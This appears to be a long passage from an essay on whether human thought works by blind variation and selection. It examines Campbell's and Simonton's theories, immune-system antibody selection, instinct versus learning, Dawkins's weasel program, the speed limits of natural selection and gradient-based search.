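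The first argument depends on complete ignorance, which is rare. Even an early spear maker would have known that a blunt point doesn't pierce and a heavy shaft is hard to throw. The second argument doesn't establish randomness either. Luck may well determine which of many trained physicists makes a discovery. But Einstein's ideas drew on years of studying physics, and a billion people without that training would have been very unlikely to reach them by chance.

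In a forum discussion of Pagel's talk, *There is nothing like "intelligence", only an evolution is going on*, one commenter objected that engineers don't improve computers by changing transistors at random. Another replied that an evolutionary program with almost no knowledge of packing held many of the records for packing circles as tightly as possible into a square, in competition with mathematicians and their software. Blind variation can clearly beat human experts at some tasks, but the fact that it does better than human thinking is poor evidence that the two work in the same way.

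| Account | What varies | What selects | What gets copied | Do gains accumulate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind variation and selective retention | Ideas | A test against the problem | Ideas, in memory and writing | Yes |
| Neuronal group selection | Local circuits | Experience, by strengthening connections | Nothing | Only as changes in strength |
| Competing firing patterns | Patterns of activity | Current perceptions and memories | The patterns | Yes, if the copying exists |
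| Inner trials | Imagined actions | A model of the world | Nothing, within one decision | Through better models and shared tools |
| Near-random ideas | Ideas | Unconscious testing, then other people | Ideas, by imitation | Yes, across a society |

### Degrees of Darwinism

One can ask how far and in what respects thought is Darwinian, rather than just whether it is. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith places evolving populations along several dimensions, including how accurate the copying is, whether success comes from an individual's own features or from accident, and how smoothly fitness changes as a design changes. *The Selfish Machine* applies these dimensions to technology.

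One problem with the idea that thinking works by blind variation is that small random changes seldom help in mathematics and programming, which are among the things human minds do best. Small changes can help a fish evolve because a slightly more streamlined fish is usually a slightly better swimmer. But a proof with one line altered at random is almost always wrong, and a program altered in the same way usually stops working.

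According to *The Selfish Machine*, the dimension that matters most for technology is direction by intelligent agents. Foresight can affect which variants come up, which ones survive, or both. Aircraft designers used plenty of trial and error, but they also knew some aerodynamics and could predict what many changes would do. A dog breeder, by contrast, may have no control over mutations but can still determine the result by choosing the parents. Dennett (2017) uses similar dimensions to describe human culture. He thinks parts of it have moved from undirected copying towards deliberate design by people who understand what they are doing.

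On this scheme, Pagel's account is close to the Darwinian end because its variation is nearly undirected. Inner trials are much further from that end, since knowledge of the world directs the selection and probably the variation. Edelman's groups also fall short of it, but because they are not copied.

### The evidence from creative work

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has done most to develop Campbell's theory and test it on creative people. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, blames half a century of disagreement on both sides' failure to define "creativity" and "blindness". He describes each idea by how likely it was to come to mind, how useful it proves, and how much the thinker knew beforehand about its usefulness. According to *Evolution, creativity, intelligence, and madness*, he counts ideas as blind when their probabilities are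 "decoupled from their utilities". Using a familiar recipe is not blind in this sense, because the idea comes to mind readily as a result of the cook already knowing that it works.

This definition deals with a common criticism. The philosopher Paul Thagard argued that a great discovery by Galileo is hardly on a par with a nonsensical thought he might have had instead. *From Something Old to Something New* replies on Simonton's behalf that blind ideas need not be equally probable, and that the theory includes a selection step that removes the nonsense.

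The definition also makes the theory harder to test. Simonton concludes that creativity and "sightedness" are inversely related, but this follows largely from what the words mean. If a creative idea has to be original and surprising, it can't be one that came readily to mind because the thinker knew it would work. So we learn little from the conclusion about how much knowledge helped the thinker get close to the idea.

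Simonton argued that Picasso's preparatory sketches for *Guernica* do not move steadily towards the finished painting. Picasso tried ideas, dropped them and went back to earlier ones, as one would expect if he could not tell in advance what would work. Gabora (2013) objects that each sketch changed the standards by which Picasso judged the next, so he was not choosing among rival versions in a single generation. This is a good objection to a strictly Darwinian reading, but not to a looser one, because Picasso did produce many versions and keep parts of some. On either reading, the changes of direction are weak evidence that he could not foresee what would work, because an artist with a clear reason for every revision will also change direction if the goal shifts.

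Creators' careers provide another test. If success comes mainly from expertise, they should get better with practice, whereas if it comes mainly from blind trials, their successes should depend more on luck and on how much they produce. According to *Theories of Creativity in Music*, the psychologist Aaron Kozbelt found that the timing of landmarks in composers' careers is hard to reconcile with either theory. He preferred the economist David Galenson's division of artists into types, broadly those who plan a work around an idea and those who work it out gradually as they go. If that is correct, creative thinking may be more blind in some artists than in others. Simonton (2001), in *Creativity as cognitive selection*, likewise allows that creativity involves more than one cognitive process.

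### The beam and the screen

Outside art, it is easier to see what a thinker knew in advance. Suppose an engineer needs a timber beam to span 4 metres and carry a load of 10 kilonewtons, about the weight of a tonne, at its middle. The bending moment there is

M = load × span ÷ 4 = 10 kN × 4 m ÷ 4 = 10 kNm

For a rectangular beam of width *b* and depth *d*, the greatest stress is 6M ÷ (*bd*²). If the beam is 100 millimetres wide and the timber can safely take 10 newtons per square millimetre, then *d*² = 60,000 and *d* is about 245 millimetres. Ignoring the beam's own weight and how far it may sag, the engineer can order one 250 millimetres deep.

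The engineer calculated the beam's depth rather than generating many beams and discarding the weak ones. One could look for variation in the earlier decision to use timber, or in how the engineer recognised which formula applied, but the depth itself came from a calculation. Campbell could have accepted this, because his subject, as *Evolution, creativity, intelligence, and madness* quotes him, was knowledge "beyond what could have been *deductively* derived" from what people already knew. His thesis therefore leaves out a large part of what engineers do.

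A chemist who screens thousands of compounds for one that blocks an enzyme comes much closer to Campbell's description. The compounds vary, the chemist selects among them by testing, and the chemist may have no idea beforehand which will work. If the chemist then makes variants of the best compounds and tests those, the process becomes fully Darwinian.

Pure screening has limits, though. Fernando and colleagues point out that a protein made of 100 amino acids, each of 20 possible kinds, can have 20¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10¹³⁰. Nobody could make more than a tiny fraction of them, so researchers have to use knowledge to decide which to include, or let successful molecules multiply and mutate in the test tube.

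Screening is also a poor example of thinking by variation and selection, because the trials take place in the laboratory rather than in the chemist's mind. The chemist has worked out that blocking this enzyme might help, that a certain test would show whether a compound blocks it, and that screening is cheaper than calculating the answer. The chemist may have worked these things out by a process quite unlike screening.

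### The regress to earlier blind trials

The engineer can use a formula instead of blind trials, and even the chemist can leave out compounds known to be poisonous. Variation guided by a model in this way is no longer blind.

Campbell asked in reply where the model came from. *The Principle of Blind Variation* applies this reply to everyday problems. People have expectations about what will work because they remember the results of earlier trial and error. Any guidance in those earlier trials must have come from trials earlier still, and so on back to natural selection. The beam formula has a history of this kind. Galileo published an analysis of beams in 1638 that overestimated their strength by a factor of three, and others took well over a century to get it right.

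The regress argument is right that the first knowledge of any kind can't have come from a process that relied on knowledge, but it doesn't follow that every later gain needs a blind step of its own. Galileo's successors could examine his reasoning and work out from the balance of forces where he had gone wrong, so his error guided their correction.

The regress also shifts the question from how thinking works to how it came to work. Someone who uses the beam formula today doesn't have to build the beams that failed before it was found, however many there were. This matters most for the power claim, because a designer with a good model doesn't have to repeat the search that produced it.

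Campbell made a stronger argument about how people go beyond what they already know. Existing knowledge limits the range of things worth trying, he held, but the trials within that range are still blind. A lock with a four-digit code, for example, has 10,000 possible codes. Somebody who knows that the code is the owner's year of birth, and that the owner was born in the twentieth century, has only 100 left to try. The choice among those 100 is blind, but calling the whole search blind would leave out the knowledge that made it a hundred times smaller.

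Mutation gets much less help of this kind. Fernando and colleagues note that it does get some, citing simulations in which populations that repeatedly faced different combinations of the same subproblems came to produce useful variants more often than expected by chance. But mutations don't occur because somebody has worked out that they would help.

Campbell's claim that blind variation underlies "all genuine increases in knowledge" may also be true by definition. If an increase counts as genuine only when nobody could have foreseen it, then every genuine increase is blind by definition. *Without Miracles* raises this worry and answers that a claim isn't false just because it can be stated as a tautology, and that this one can also be stated in a form that evidence could refute. Pagel's version is refutable, and cases like the beam count against it.

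### What remains of blindness

If "blind" is weakened, the thesis becomes much more plausible but loses most of its force as an objection to the power claim. *A Neurocognitive Framework for Human Creative Thought* reports a broad consensus that human creativity is partly sighted, meaning that what people try depends to some extent on what is likely to work. On that view, people often consider several possibilities and reject most of them, and near the limits of their knowledge they can't tell in advance which will succeed. This is compatible with design. For example, an engineer who does the calculations for three possible beams and builds the cheapest has also varied and selected.

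Besides working faster, a better designer could therefore make fewer bad attempts because it knew more. But the weakened thesis implies that it would still have to experiment wherever its models could not predict the outcome, and sometimes wait for the results.

No one knows how much of human thinking is blind in this remaining sense. *A Neurocognitive Framework for Human Creative Thought* points out that current creativity tests give a single score that combines coming up with ideas and judging them. A person who has a few ideas, all of them good, could score as well as one who has hundreds and silently discards most of them.

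## Where organisms use selection and where they use built-in solutions

Biologists have observed competition among cells and among nerve fibres, though nobody has yet observed it among ideas in a brain. The reply to the evolutionary objection is based on such cases. It holds that organisms use variation and selection mainly when they have no built-in solution. The immune system provides the best-documented test of this claim, and nerve growth and animal behaviour provide others.

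### Exploratory processes

Erden's distinction between predictable and unpredictable needs applies to ordinary growth as well as to infections. Muscles, nerves and blood vessels must match bones whose size depends on food as well as genes. Erden says bodies meet needs like these through "exploratory processes", in which they produce many variants of a structure and a signal determines which ones last.

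A growing limb, for example, at first contains only the precursors of bone and skin. Many nerve fibres then grow into it, and those that reach a muscle become stable while the rest withdraw. This also makes evolution easier, because a mutation that lengthens a bone can be useful straight away, without matching mutations for the nerves and blood vessels, which adjust to whatever bone is there.

Only the nerve fibres in this example clearly involve selection, though. According to Erden, muscle precursors position themselves in response to signals from bone and skin, and blood vessels grow towards cells that are short of oxygen. A rule such as "grow towards the signal" can fit a vessel to any limb without a surplus of variants to select from. Some animals also respond to their surroundings by rule. *Plasticity via feedback reduces the cost of developmental instability* describes water fleas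 that detect chemicals from predators and change how they develop. A flea inherits this response, so it doesn't have to try out several body shapes.

Erden therefore goes too far in calling variation and selection "a universal mechanism" for cases where the body can't know in advance what it will need. But the reply doesn't depend on the mechanism being universal. The reply is that organisms usually lack a ready-made answer where they use selection, and this can be true even if they often manage without selection when they lack one.

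Erden is more cautious about whether intelligence itself is evolutionary. He notes that the pruning of brain connections continues in adults on a smaller scale, but he calls theories of selection among groups of neurons or patterns of firing, including Edelman's, "relatively speculative". He concludes that selection inside the body is indispensable for at least some aspects of cognition, especially learning, but that nobody knows how far it determines complex thought.

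Erden also gives a general reason to expect selection in any intelligent agent. Several models of the world may fit everything an agent has seen and still differ in how well they will work later. Since the agent can't tell which will work best, he thinks the natural course is to keep several and discard those that fail. This is a good argument for keeping more than one hypothesis, but not for generating them blindly.

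### How the body makes antibodies

The human body has some built-in defences and others that it develops by selection during life. The built-in defences, called innate immunity, rely on inherited receptors. Some Toll-like receptors, for example, respond to molecules that many microbes share, such as lipopolysaccharide, found in the outer coat of many bacteria. Animals have met these molecules in every generation, so natural selection has had many chances to produce receptors for them.

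Antibodies are proteins that stick to a particular target, called an antigen, and usually mark it for destruction. In the 1890s the German scientist Paul Ehrlich proposed that people inherit these ready-made too. *Without Miracles* describes how Karl Landsteiner undermined this theory by showing that animals can make antibodies against artificial chemicals, which none of their ancestors could have encountered. From 1930 a rival theory held that the antigen acts as a mould on which the body shapes the antibody, a process that would require neither inherited antibodies nor selection. But this theory couldn't explain why antibodies soon outnumber their supposed moulds, why the body responds faster to a second infection, or why later antibodies fit better than early ones.

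In the 1950s the immunologists Niels Jerne and Macfarlane Burnet developed the theory that biologists now accept, in which the body makes a great variety of antibodies in advance and the antigen selects among them. It works roughly like this:

1. Each developing B cell, the type of white blood cell that makes antibodies, assembles its own antibody gene. For one half of the antibody, the heavy chain, it joins three segments of DNA at random. *Longitudinal analysis of drift in the circulating human antibody repertoire* reports that people have 39 to 56 segments of one type, 23 to 27 of another and 6 of the last, which allows roughly 5,000 to 9,000 combinations. The cell also adds random letters of DNA at the joints, which increases the variety enormously. It then assembles the other half, the light chain, in a similar way.
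2. Immature cells die if their receptors bind to the body's own molecules.
3. The survivors circulate. *Antibodies and cryptographic hash functions* puts the number of B cells and T cells (related white blood cells with receptors of their own) at 10¹¹ to 10¹², and the number of different receptors in one person at 10⁷ to 10¹⁰.
4. When an antigen binds to a B cell's receptor, the cell multiplies. Some of its descendants release antibodies and others remain as a memory of the infection.
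5. Many descendants also mutate their antibody genes and compete to bind the antigen again. *Immunoglobulins or Antibodies* gives a rate of about one mutation per 1,000 letters, roughly a million times the rate of spontaneous mutation in other cells. The cells that bind best multiply and mutate further.

This is a fully Darwinian process. The mutations are blind, but *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape* found that some positions in the gene mutate more readily than others, and that this bias, along with binding strength, affects which changes build up.

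The body also controls when the mutations happen. The variable parts of the two antibody genes come to about 700 letters, so at the usual rate each new cell would gain 0.7 mutations on average, and far more of them are harmful than helpful. This is a problem for the most successful cells, whose descendants may divide many times before the next test. In the heavy chain alone, about two-thirds of new cells escape mutation at each division. After ten divisions, the number that still had the original version would be

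1,024 × (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 18

or less than 2 percent. Pae, Schwan and colleagues (2025), in *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting*, looked at twelve such bursts of growth in mice and found that the original version made up 32 percent of the family on average. In further experiments, they found that mutation stops while the cells are dividing rapidly and resumes afterwards. In other words, the body largely stops experimenting while it copies an antibody that works, much as the reply would lead one to expect.

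### When a built-in defence is worth having

Mayer, Mora and colleagues (2015) worked out which defence suits which kind of germ in *Diversity of immune strategies explained by adaptation to pathogen statistics*. In their model, an absent germ appears in the next generation with probability α, and one that is present disappears with probability β. In the long run, the germ is present in a fraction α/(α + β) of generations. If α and β are large, it comes and goes quickly, and if they are small, it stays or stays away for many generations.

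Every defence involves a trade-off between the cost of keeping it ready and the cost of an infection. With the costs that Mayer and colleagues use as an illustration, infection without any defence costs 3 on the model's scale of lost reproduction. A defence that is always fully ready costs 1 in every generation, whether the germ is there or not. A minimal defence costs nothing until the germ arrives and then 1.8, because the body has to build up its response. If the germ comes and goes quickly, the minimal defence is cheaper on average than the fully ready one when

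1.8 × share of generations with the germ < 1

which means when the germ is present in fewer than about 56 percent of generations. (Near that point, something in between is better than either.) Common germs therefore favour a permanent defence, as with Toll-like receptors, and rare ones favour a small stock of cells that multiply only when they are needed.

This supports the reply because it predicts, from how germs behave, where flexible defences should replace built-in ones. But it explains only why the body keeps a few cells of each type and multiplies the useful ones, not why it creates those types at random.

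Bacteria have a flexible defence that needs no random variants. In the CRISPR system, a bacterium copies a piece of an invading virus's DNA into its own genome, and its descendants can then recognise the virus. In Mayer and colleagues' model, this works best against germs that are rare but stay for a long time once they appear. Animals with adaptive immunity all rely on random receptors instead, even though these use a lot of resources and can cause the body to attack itself. *Generation of Individual Diversity* proposes that they do so because randomness makes individuals different from one another, so a germ can't evolve a way past everyone's defences at once. If so, random variation has an advantage besides making up for a lack of foresight, and animals might use it even against germs they could have prepared for.

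### Unforeseeable answers and answers too long to store

An organism may lack a built-in answer because its ancestors never faced the problem, or because the answer would take up too much space in its genome. Landsteiner's artificial chemicals are an example of the first case. A larger genome would not have helped, because natural selection could not have favored an answer to chemicals that no ancestor had encountered.

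The wiring of the brain is the standard example of an answer that is too long. *Without Miracles* compares about 3.5 billion letters in the human genome with about 10¹⁵ connections in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Each letter of DNA can store two bits, so the genome has room for about 7 billion bits. Picking out one neuron from ten billion takes about 33 bits, so a list giving the target of every connection would require

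10¹⁵ × 33 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁶ bits

which is more than four million times what the genome can hold. The gap would still be huge if the estimate of connections were ten times too high.

But genes don't have to list every connection in the brain. A short rule such as "connect to your nearest neighbours" can produce billions of connections. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that evolution has compressed much of the brain's wiring into rules because it had to pass through a "genomic bottleneck". Genes can evidently encode a good deal of behaviour within this limit. Colts can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. So the genome is too small to list every connection, but this alone does not show that selection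 supplies the rest.

Experiments show that brains use both built-in rules and selection. In the 1950s the neuroscientist Roger Sperry moved nerve fibres from a fish's eye to the wrong part of its brain, and they grew back to the right part. Fibres probably find the right region by following chemical signals, but the signals don't lead them to exactly the right cells. In a newborn cat, fibres from both eyes reach the same small patches of the visual cortex, but in an adult each patch has fibres from only one eye. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of newborn cats, even a week was enough to change the connections, and the open eye ended up with more than its usual share. Whole neurons also die. One area of the chicken's spinal cord has more than 20,000 neurons in the embryo and only about 12,000 in the adult.

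If the genome spelled out each antibody receptor separately, even ten million of them, the low estimate for one person, would take 7 billion letters, twice the genome's length. More storage could in principle replace selection where an answer is merely long, but it can't provide answers to problems that nobody could have foreseen, and antibodies have to deal with those too.

### Instinct and learning

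In behaviour, the built-in solution is instinct, and the alternative is learning from experience. Zador compares two imaginary species. Members of one are born with 98 percent of their adult abilities, while members of the other start at 50 percent and need a month to learn the rest. If both end up equally capable, the first species outcompetes the other because more of its young survive and they can breed sooner. Learning is worth the delay only if it eventually leads to better performance. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to search in trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit trees are.

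In the usual theory, whether organisms use selection or built-in solutions depends on how fast their environment changes. According to *Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment*, flexibility tends to evolve when conditions change too fast between generations for genes to keep up, but slowly enough within a lifetime for early experience to remain useful. For example, an animal can inherit a taste for the best food if that food is always the same. If the best food changes every generation, the young have to find it for themselves, but if it changes every day, what they learned the day before doesn't help.

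Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, tested this theory with 1,000 simulated animals. Each had a small neural network that judged food by a cue such as colour or smell. Each animal lived for 500 steps, first sampling foods and adjusting its network, then choosing among five foods at a time. Animals that gathered more energy had more offspring, which inherited the parent's original network but nothing the parent had learned. The cue that marked the best food changed every 1, 10 or 100 generations. Learning evolved readily, but was less likely to do so when the environment was fairly constant or lives were short. Where learning did evolve, the rate of environmental change had surprisingly little effect on how long the animals spent learning.

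These animals did not learn by generating variants and keeping the best. After each sample, the network changed according to the rule

change in connection = learning rate × (actual quality − predicted quality) × activity of the sending neuron

The error therefore determined whether each connection became stronger or weaker, and by how much. This limits how far the theory can support the reply. The theory addresses when animals should rely on experience instead of instinct, but they can use experience in ways other than blind trial and error.

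Instinct also shapes what real animals can learn from experience. *Origins of Knowledge* describes the classic finding that rats learn more easily to connect tastes with sickness, and sights and sounds with electric shocks, than the other way round. In another experiment, the biologists Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens raised dozens of generations of fruit flies in settings where either colour or smell went with a bad taste. Their results suggest that flies evolve to learn more readily from the kind of cue that was reliable for their ancestors. Rats can't know beforehand whether a new food is safe, but they inherit good ways of testing it. These are so good, according to Cosmides and Tooby, that rats routinely outwit people who try to poison them.

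Not every unpredictable situation requires learning. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz described a greylag goose rolling a stray egg back to her nest as a fixed pattern of movement. *Without Miracles* objects that a truly fixed movement would often fail, because the egg lies at a different distance each time and the ground is uneven. The goose has to keep correcting her movements. She inherits a way of reaching the goal that works in many slightly different situations.

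Animals with short lives can also learn. Zrelec, Zini and colleagues (2013), in *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions*, let fruit flies taste pleasant apple-flavoured food and unpleasant orange-flavoured food, or the reverse, and then released them in a large greenhouse. Flies given the pleasant apple food were more likely than the others to fly to the smell of apple. Even so, Zador thinks most of what insects do is innate.

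### Selection where a fixed answer seems possible

It would count against the reply if organisms often used selection when a built-in answer was available. The immune system seems to do this when it makes receptors at random and then kills cells whose receptors bind to the body's own molecules, even though a person's genes already specify the body's proteins. Selection is probably needed because many of these receptors have never existed before, so no inherited list could identify the dangerous ones. Using random variation for one task has therefore created a second task that also requires selection.

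Common infections are a harder case. *Public antibodies* reports that different people often make similar antibodies against the same part of an antigen. If such an antibody is useful generation after generation, people could in principle inherit it ready-made, but everyone has to produce it anew. However, in the human studies that *Conserved heavy/light contacts and germline preferences revealed by a large-scale analysis* pooled, only about 1,100 of 3.4 million different antibodies appeared in more than one study. Raybould, Marks and colleagues (2021) point out in *Public Baseline and shared response structures* that antibodies with different sequences can still bind the same target. People may usually be making different antibodies against the same target.

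Muscles raise another difficulty. In a developing mammal, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre, but in an adult each fibre has exactly one. The final arrangement is always the same, so the reason for using selection can't be that the outside world is unpredictable. Some of the sorting in the visual system also seems to happen before birth, using spontaneous activity in the retina. In these cases the genes don't specify which neuron should connect where. It may not matter which neuron keeps the connection, as long as one does, and selection is a simple way to get an orderly result from untidy growth.

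None of these is a clear counterexample, but partly because the reply is so hard to refute. Whenever an organism uses selection, one can say that it would have used a complete built-in answer if it had one. The reply is informative only if we can tell independently when a built-in answer would have been better. The models of immunity and learning let us do this, and on the whole they support the reply, but there is no comparable test for human thought.

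The reply also doesn't address how good selection is at finding answers. Selection can be a fallback and still work where built-in solutions would probably fail. An immune system that selects among millions of random receptors can often find one that binds to a chemical invented last year, whereas one that relied only on inherited receptors would have little chance of doing so.

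## Blind search, guided search and design compared

Random receptors would be useless if the body could not tell which ones bind. Any search by trial and error likewise depends on how much information each trial provides, and we can quantify this with a simple example.

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins imagined a monkey typing at random on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar, and asked how long it would take to type METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, a line from *Hamlet*. The phrase has 28 characters, so there are 27²⁸, or about 10⁴⁰, possible strings of that length. A computer that had tested ten million strings a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10²⁵ of them.

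### Finding the phrase

Dawkins then had a computer start from a random string, copy it repeatedly with occasional errors, pick the copy that most resembled the phrase, and repeat the process from that copy. One run reached the phrase in 43 generations. The errors were as random as the monkey's typing, but the program kept partly correct strings and built on them.

Counting generations understates the number of tests this method needs, because the computer has to score every copy. With 100 copies per generation, 43 generations would come to 4,300 tests. A simpler procedure needs far fewer. It starts with any string and scores it by how many characters are right. It then tries the other 26 symbols in the first place until the score shows which one belongs there, and does the same for each remaining place. This takes at most 1 + 28 × 26 = 729 tests. It requires no knowledge of English, and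 each substitution is as blind as a mutation.

Now suppose the feedback shows which characters are right, not just how many. The searcher can type 28 As, then 28 Bs and so on, note where each letter belongs, and have the whole phrase after at most 27 tests. At worst, both procedures try nearly every symbol in every place, but detailed feedback lets the searcher check all 28 places at once.

It also helps to remember failures. *There's plenty of time for evolution* (2010) considers a searcher who keeps the right letters but replaces the wrong ones at random, so that the same wrong letter can come up again. For L characters and K symbols, the average number of rounds is approximately

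(ln L + 0.577) ÷ ln(K ÷ (K − 1)) + ½

which is about 104 for Dawkins's phrase.

| Method | Feedback from each test | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing whole strings | Right or wrong | Up to about 10⁴⁰ |
| Copying with errors and keeping the best | Number of right characters | About 4,300, with 100 copies in each of 43 generations |
| Changing one character at a time | Number of right characters | 729 at most |
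| Choosing each guess as cleverly as possible | Number of right characters | At least 28 in the worst case |
| Replacing wrong characters at random | Which characters are right | About 104 on average |
| Trying each symbol everywhere in turn | Which characters are right | 27 at most |

The figure for the cleverest guesses comes from information theory. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so picking out one string takes 28 × log₂27, or about 133 bits. Each test gives the number of right characters, from 0 to 28, and so at most log₂29, or about 4.9 bits. Dividing 133 by 4.9 gives just over 27, so no method can guarantee finding an arbitrary string in fewer than 28 tests.

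The board game Mastermind poses the same problem if players score only the right colours in the right places. *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries* (2020) proves that when there are as many colours as places, a good strategy almost always finds the code in a number of guesses proportional to its length. If the codebreaker changes one place at a time, the number of guesses grows with the square of the length. The faster strategy is to change many places at once and combine several scores to work out which colour belongs in each place.

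Most of the improvement comes from the feedback. Replacing "right or wrong" with a count of correct characters reduces the number of tests by a factor of about 10³⁷, even for a searcher who uses the count in the simplest way. Using the count as cleverly as possible could reduce it by at most another factor of 26. This matters for the power claim because people's enormous advantage over blind guessing doesn't show that a still better thinker would have a similar advantage over people.

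A thinker can escape this limit by knowing something about the phrase beforehand. English is very predictable, and the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that it carries only about one bit per letter for a reader who has seen plenty of the preceding text. At a more cautious two bits per character, about 2⁵⁶ (7 × 10¹⁶) plausible phrases remain, down from 10⁴⁰. A computer that makes ten million tests a second, and is told only whether each guess is right or wrong, might still need more than two centuries to find the phrase. Someone who knows *Hamlet* and has the first few letters may need only one test.

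Dawkins's example makes selection's task easier in some ways. Dawkins himself warned that evolution has no distant target with which to compare its products, and that what counts in nature is survival and reproduction now. The score also rewards each right letter whatever the others are. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) calculates how much this matters. Let L be the number of letters and p the chance that a particular wrong letter comes right in a given generation. If the letters can come right in any order, the search takes about (ln L + 0.577) ÷ p generations, which is 3.9 ÷ p for Dawkins's phrase. If each letter counts only once all the earlier ones are right, the time grows in proportion to L, and the phrase takes about seven times as long. For a billion letters, the two times are roughly 21 ÷ p and a billion ÷ p. If no letter earned credit until the whole phrase was right,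 Dawkins's program would do no better than random typing.

### The speed limits of natural selection

In Dawkins's program, the best copy takes over immediately, whereas in nature a useful mutation has to spread through births and deaths, which takes time and often fails. Roberts and Josephs (2026), in *Summary statistics and approximate bayesian computation are comparable to convolutional neural networks*, recall that early twentieth-century naturalists doubted whether selection was fast enough to matter. The first mathematical models showed that chance eliminates most beneficial mutations, but that enough survive over evolutionary time.

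Suppose that carriers of a mutation leave on average 1 + s times as many offspring as others. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out in the 1920s that a single new copy has a chance of about 2s of spreading to the whole population. A mutation with a 3 percent advantage, which is large, therefore disappears about 94 times out of 100. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* generalizes this chance to 2s ÷ ρ², where ρ² is the variance in the number of offspring. The more reproduction depends on luck, the less likely a good mutation is to survive. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* tested the simpler rule in a simulated population of 250,000, with 200,000 runs for each size of advantage, and confirmed it only for small advantages.

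If the mutation does spread, it takes about

2 ln(N) ÷ s

generations in a population of N. Yudkowsky's essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* uses this formula to show how slow selection is. Take a population of a million and a copying error rate of one in 100 million per letter of DNA. A particular mutation then turns up about once in 100 generations. If it gives a 3 percent advantage, about one occurrence in 17 succeeds, so the population waits some 1,700 generations for a successful one, which then needs another 920 to spread. With 25 years to a generation, changing one letter of DNA would take around 65,000 years.

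Many mutations can spread at the same time, so a species can change more than one letter every 65,000 years. In *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint*, Stephan (2025) models two mutations that start in different individuals and compete as they spread. When chromosomes exchange parts, a descendant can end up with both. If such exchanges are frequent enough, the combination spreads faster than a single mutation with the smaller of the two advantages would. Stephan estimates that in one African fruit fly population, about 20 further successful mutations could arise on a chromosome while the first is still spreading.

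Natural selection is slower to produce parts that depend on one another. Yudkowsky considers a gene B that gives a 5 percent advantage, but only to animals that also have gene A. While 1 percent of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05 percent, and a new copy has only a one in a thousand chance of spreading. B is therefore unlikely to spread until A is common. *The Wonder of Evolution* explains that complex machinery can still evolve this way. A later version of A may come to depend on B, then a new part C on both, until removing any piece breaks the whole. This resembles the search in which letters must become correct in a fixed order. A programmer can write interdependent parts together because she knows what each is for.

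Another measure of evolution's speed is the amount of information that selection adds to the genome. Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents with 16 children, only two of whom reproduce. Going from 16 to 2 halves the number three times, which is 3 bits of selection. Dawkins's program also averaged about 3 bits per generation, with 133 bits in 43 generations. Mammals have fewer young, and Yudkowsky put their limit at about 1 bit per generation.

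The physicist David MacKay found that this limit holds for populations that depend on mutation alone, but that sex can raise it to around √G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) reports the same contrast. Sex has this effect because it shuffles existing variants into new combinations. Suppose that 10,000 genes each come in a better and a worse version, equally common. The average child has 5,000 of the better versions, with a standard deviation of 50. If only the top half of the children breed, the next generation will average about 40 more. With four times as many genes, the gain would double.

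*Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* accepts that information can build up at the square-root rate, given many beneficial mutations, random mating and perfect selection. MacKay's calculation also assumes that each gene adds to fitness independently of the others, which real genes often don't. But even a small part of the gain he calculated would matter here, because sex is one of the few changes to how selection works that Yudkowsky allows. For a genome of three billion letters, √G is about 55,000, so sex may have made evolution thousands of times faster.

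Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit. They count as information the difference that selection makes to what would have evolved by chance, so that fixing n letters of DNA adds 2n bits. The gain per generation is then at most

k × N × C

where N is the population size, C measures how much fitness varies, and k is 2 if selection acts on both parents and 1 if there is only one parent. With N = 10,000, C = 0.03 and two parents, the limit is 600 bits. A population can approach it only if selection on each gene is weak. Strong selection uses up much of the variation in fitness on making a gene spread faster, which adds nothing to the final result.

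Human ancestors have had perhaps 240,000 generations since they split from the ancestors of chimpanzees. Selection could have added 30 kilobytes of information to the genome at 1 bit per generation, or about 18 megabytes at 600 bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that real populations sustained a rate near the higher one, because some selection was probably strong and some of it later reversed. Either total would have to cover everything that selection changed, including teeth and immunity as well as brains.

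### Selection as a rough gradient

Natural selection gets little information from each life and death. Gradient descent, the method engineers normally use to train neural networks, gets much more from each test. The gradient is a list of slopes that shows, for every adjustable number in the network, how much the error would change if that number changed slightly. The update rule is

new θ = θ − η × ∇L(θ)

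where θ is the list of adjustable numbers, L is the error, ∇L is its gradient and η sets the size of the step. Each number moves in the direction that reduces the error, and it moves further where the slope is steeper.

Measuring the slopes by changing one number at a time would take a million extra tests for a million numbers. Calculus gives all the slopes with about as much computation as a few tests, however many numbers there are. This is like learning about all 28 letters at once, and also learning which way each one should move.

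This works only if someone can calculate the slopes. When there is nothing to go on but a score, engineers can use evolution strategies, a family of methods that estimate the gradient from random variants:

g = 1 ÷ (mσ) × Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) × εᵢ

Here m is the number of variants, each εᵢ is a list of random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, σ sets the size of the changes, and F is the score to maximize. The engineer then moves θ slightly in the direction of g.

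The formula multiplies each random change by the score it earned, so changes that did well count for more. Take a single number x with the score F = −(x − 3)², which is highest at x = 3. Starting from x = 0, a change of +0.1 scores −8.41 and a change of −0.1 scores −9.61. With σ = 0.1 and ε equal to 1 and −1, the estimate is

(−8.41 + 9.61) ÷ (2 × 0.1) = 6

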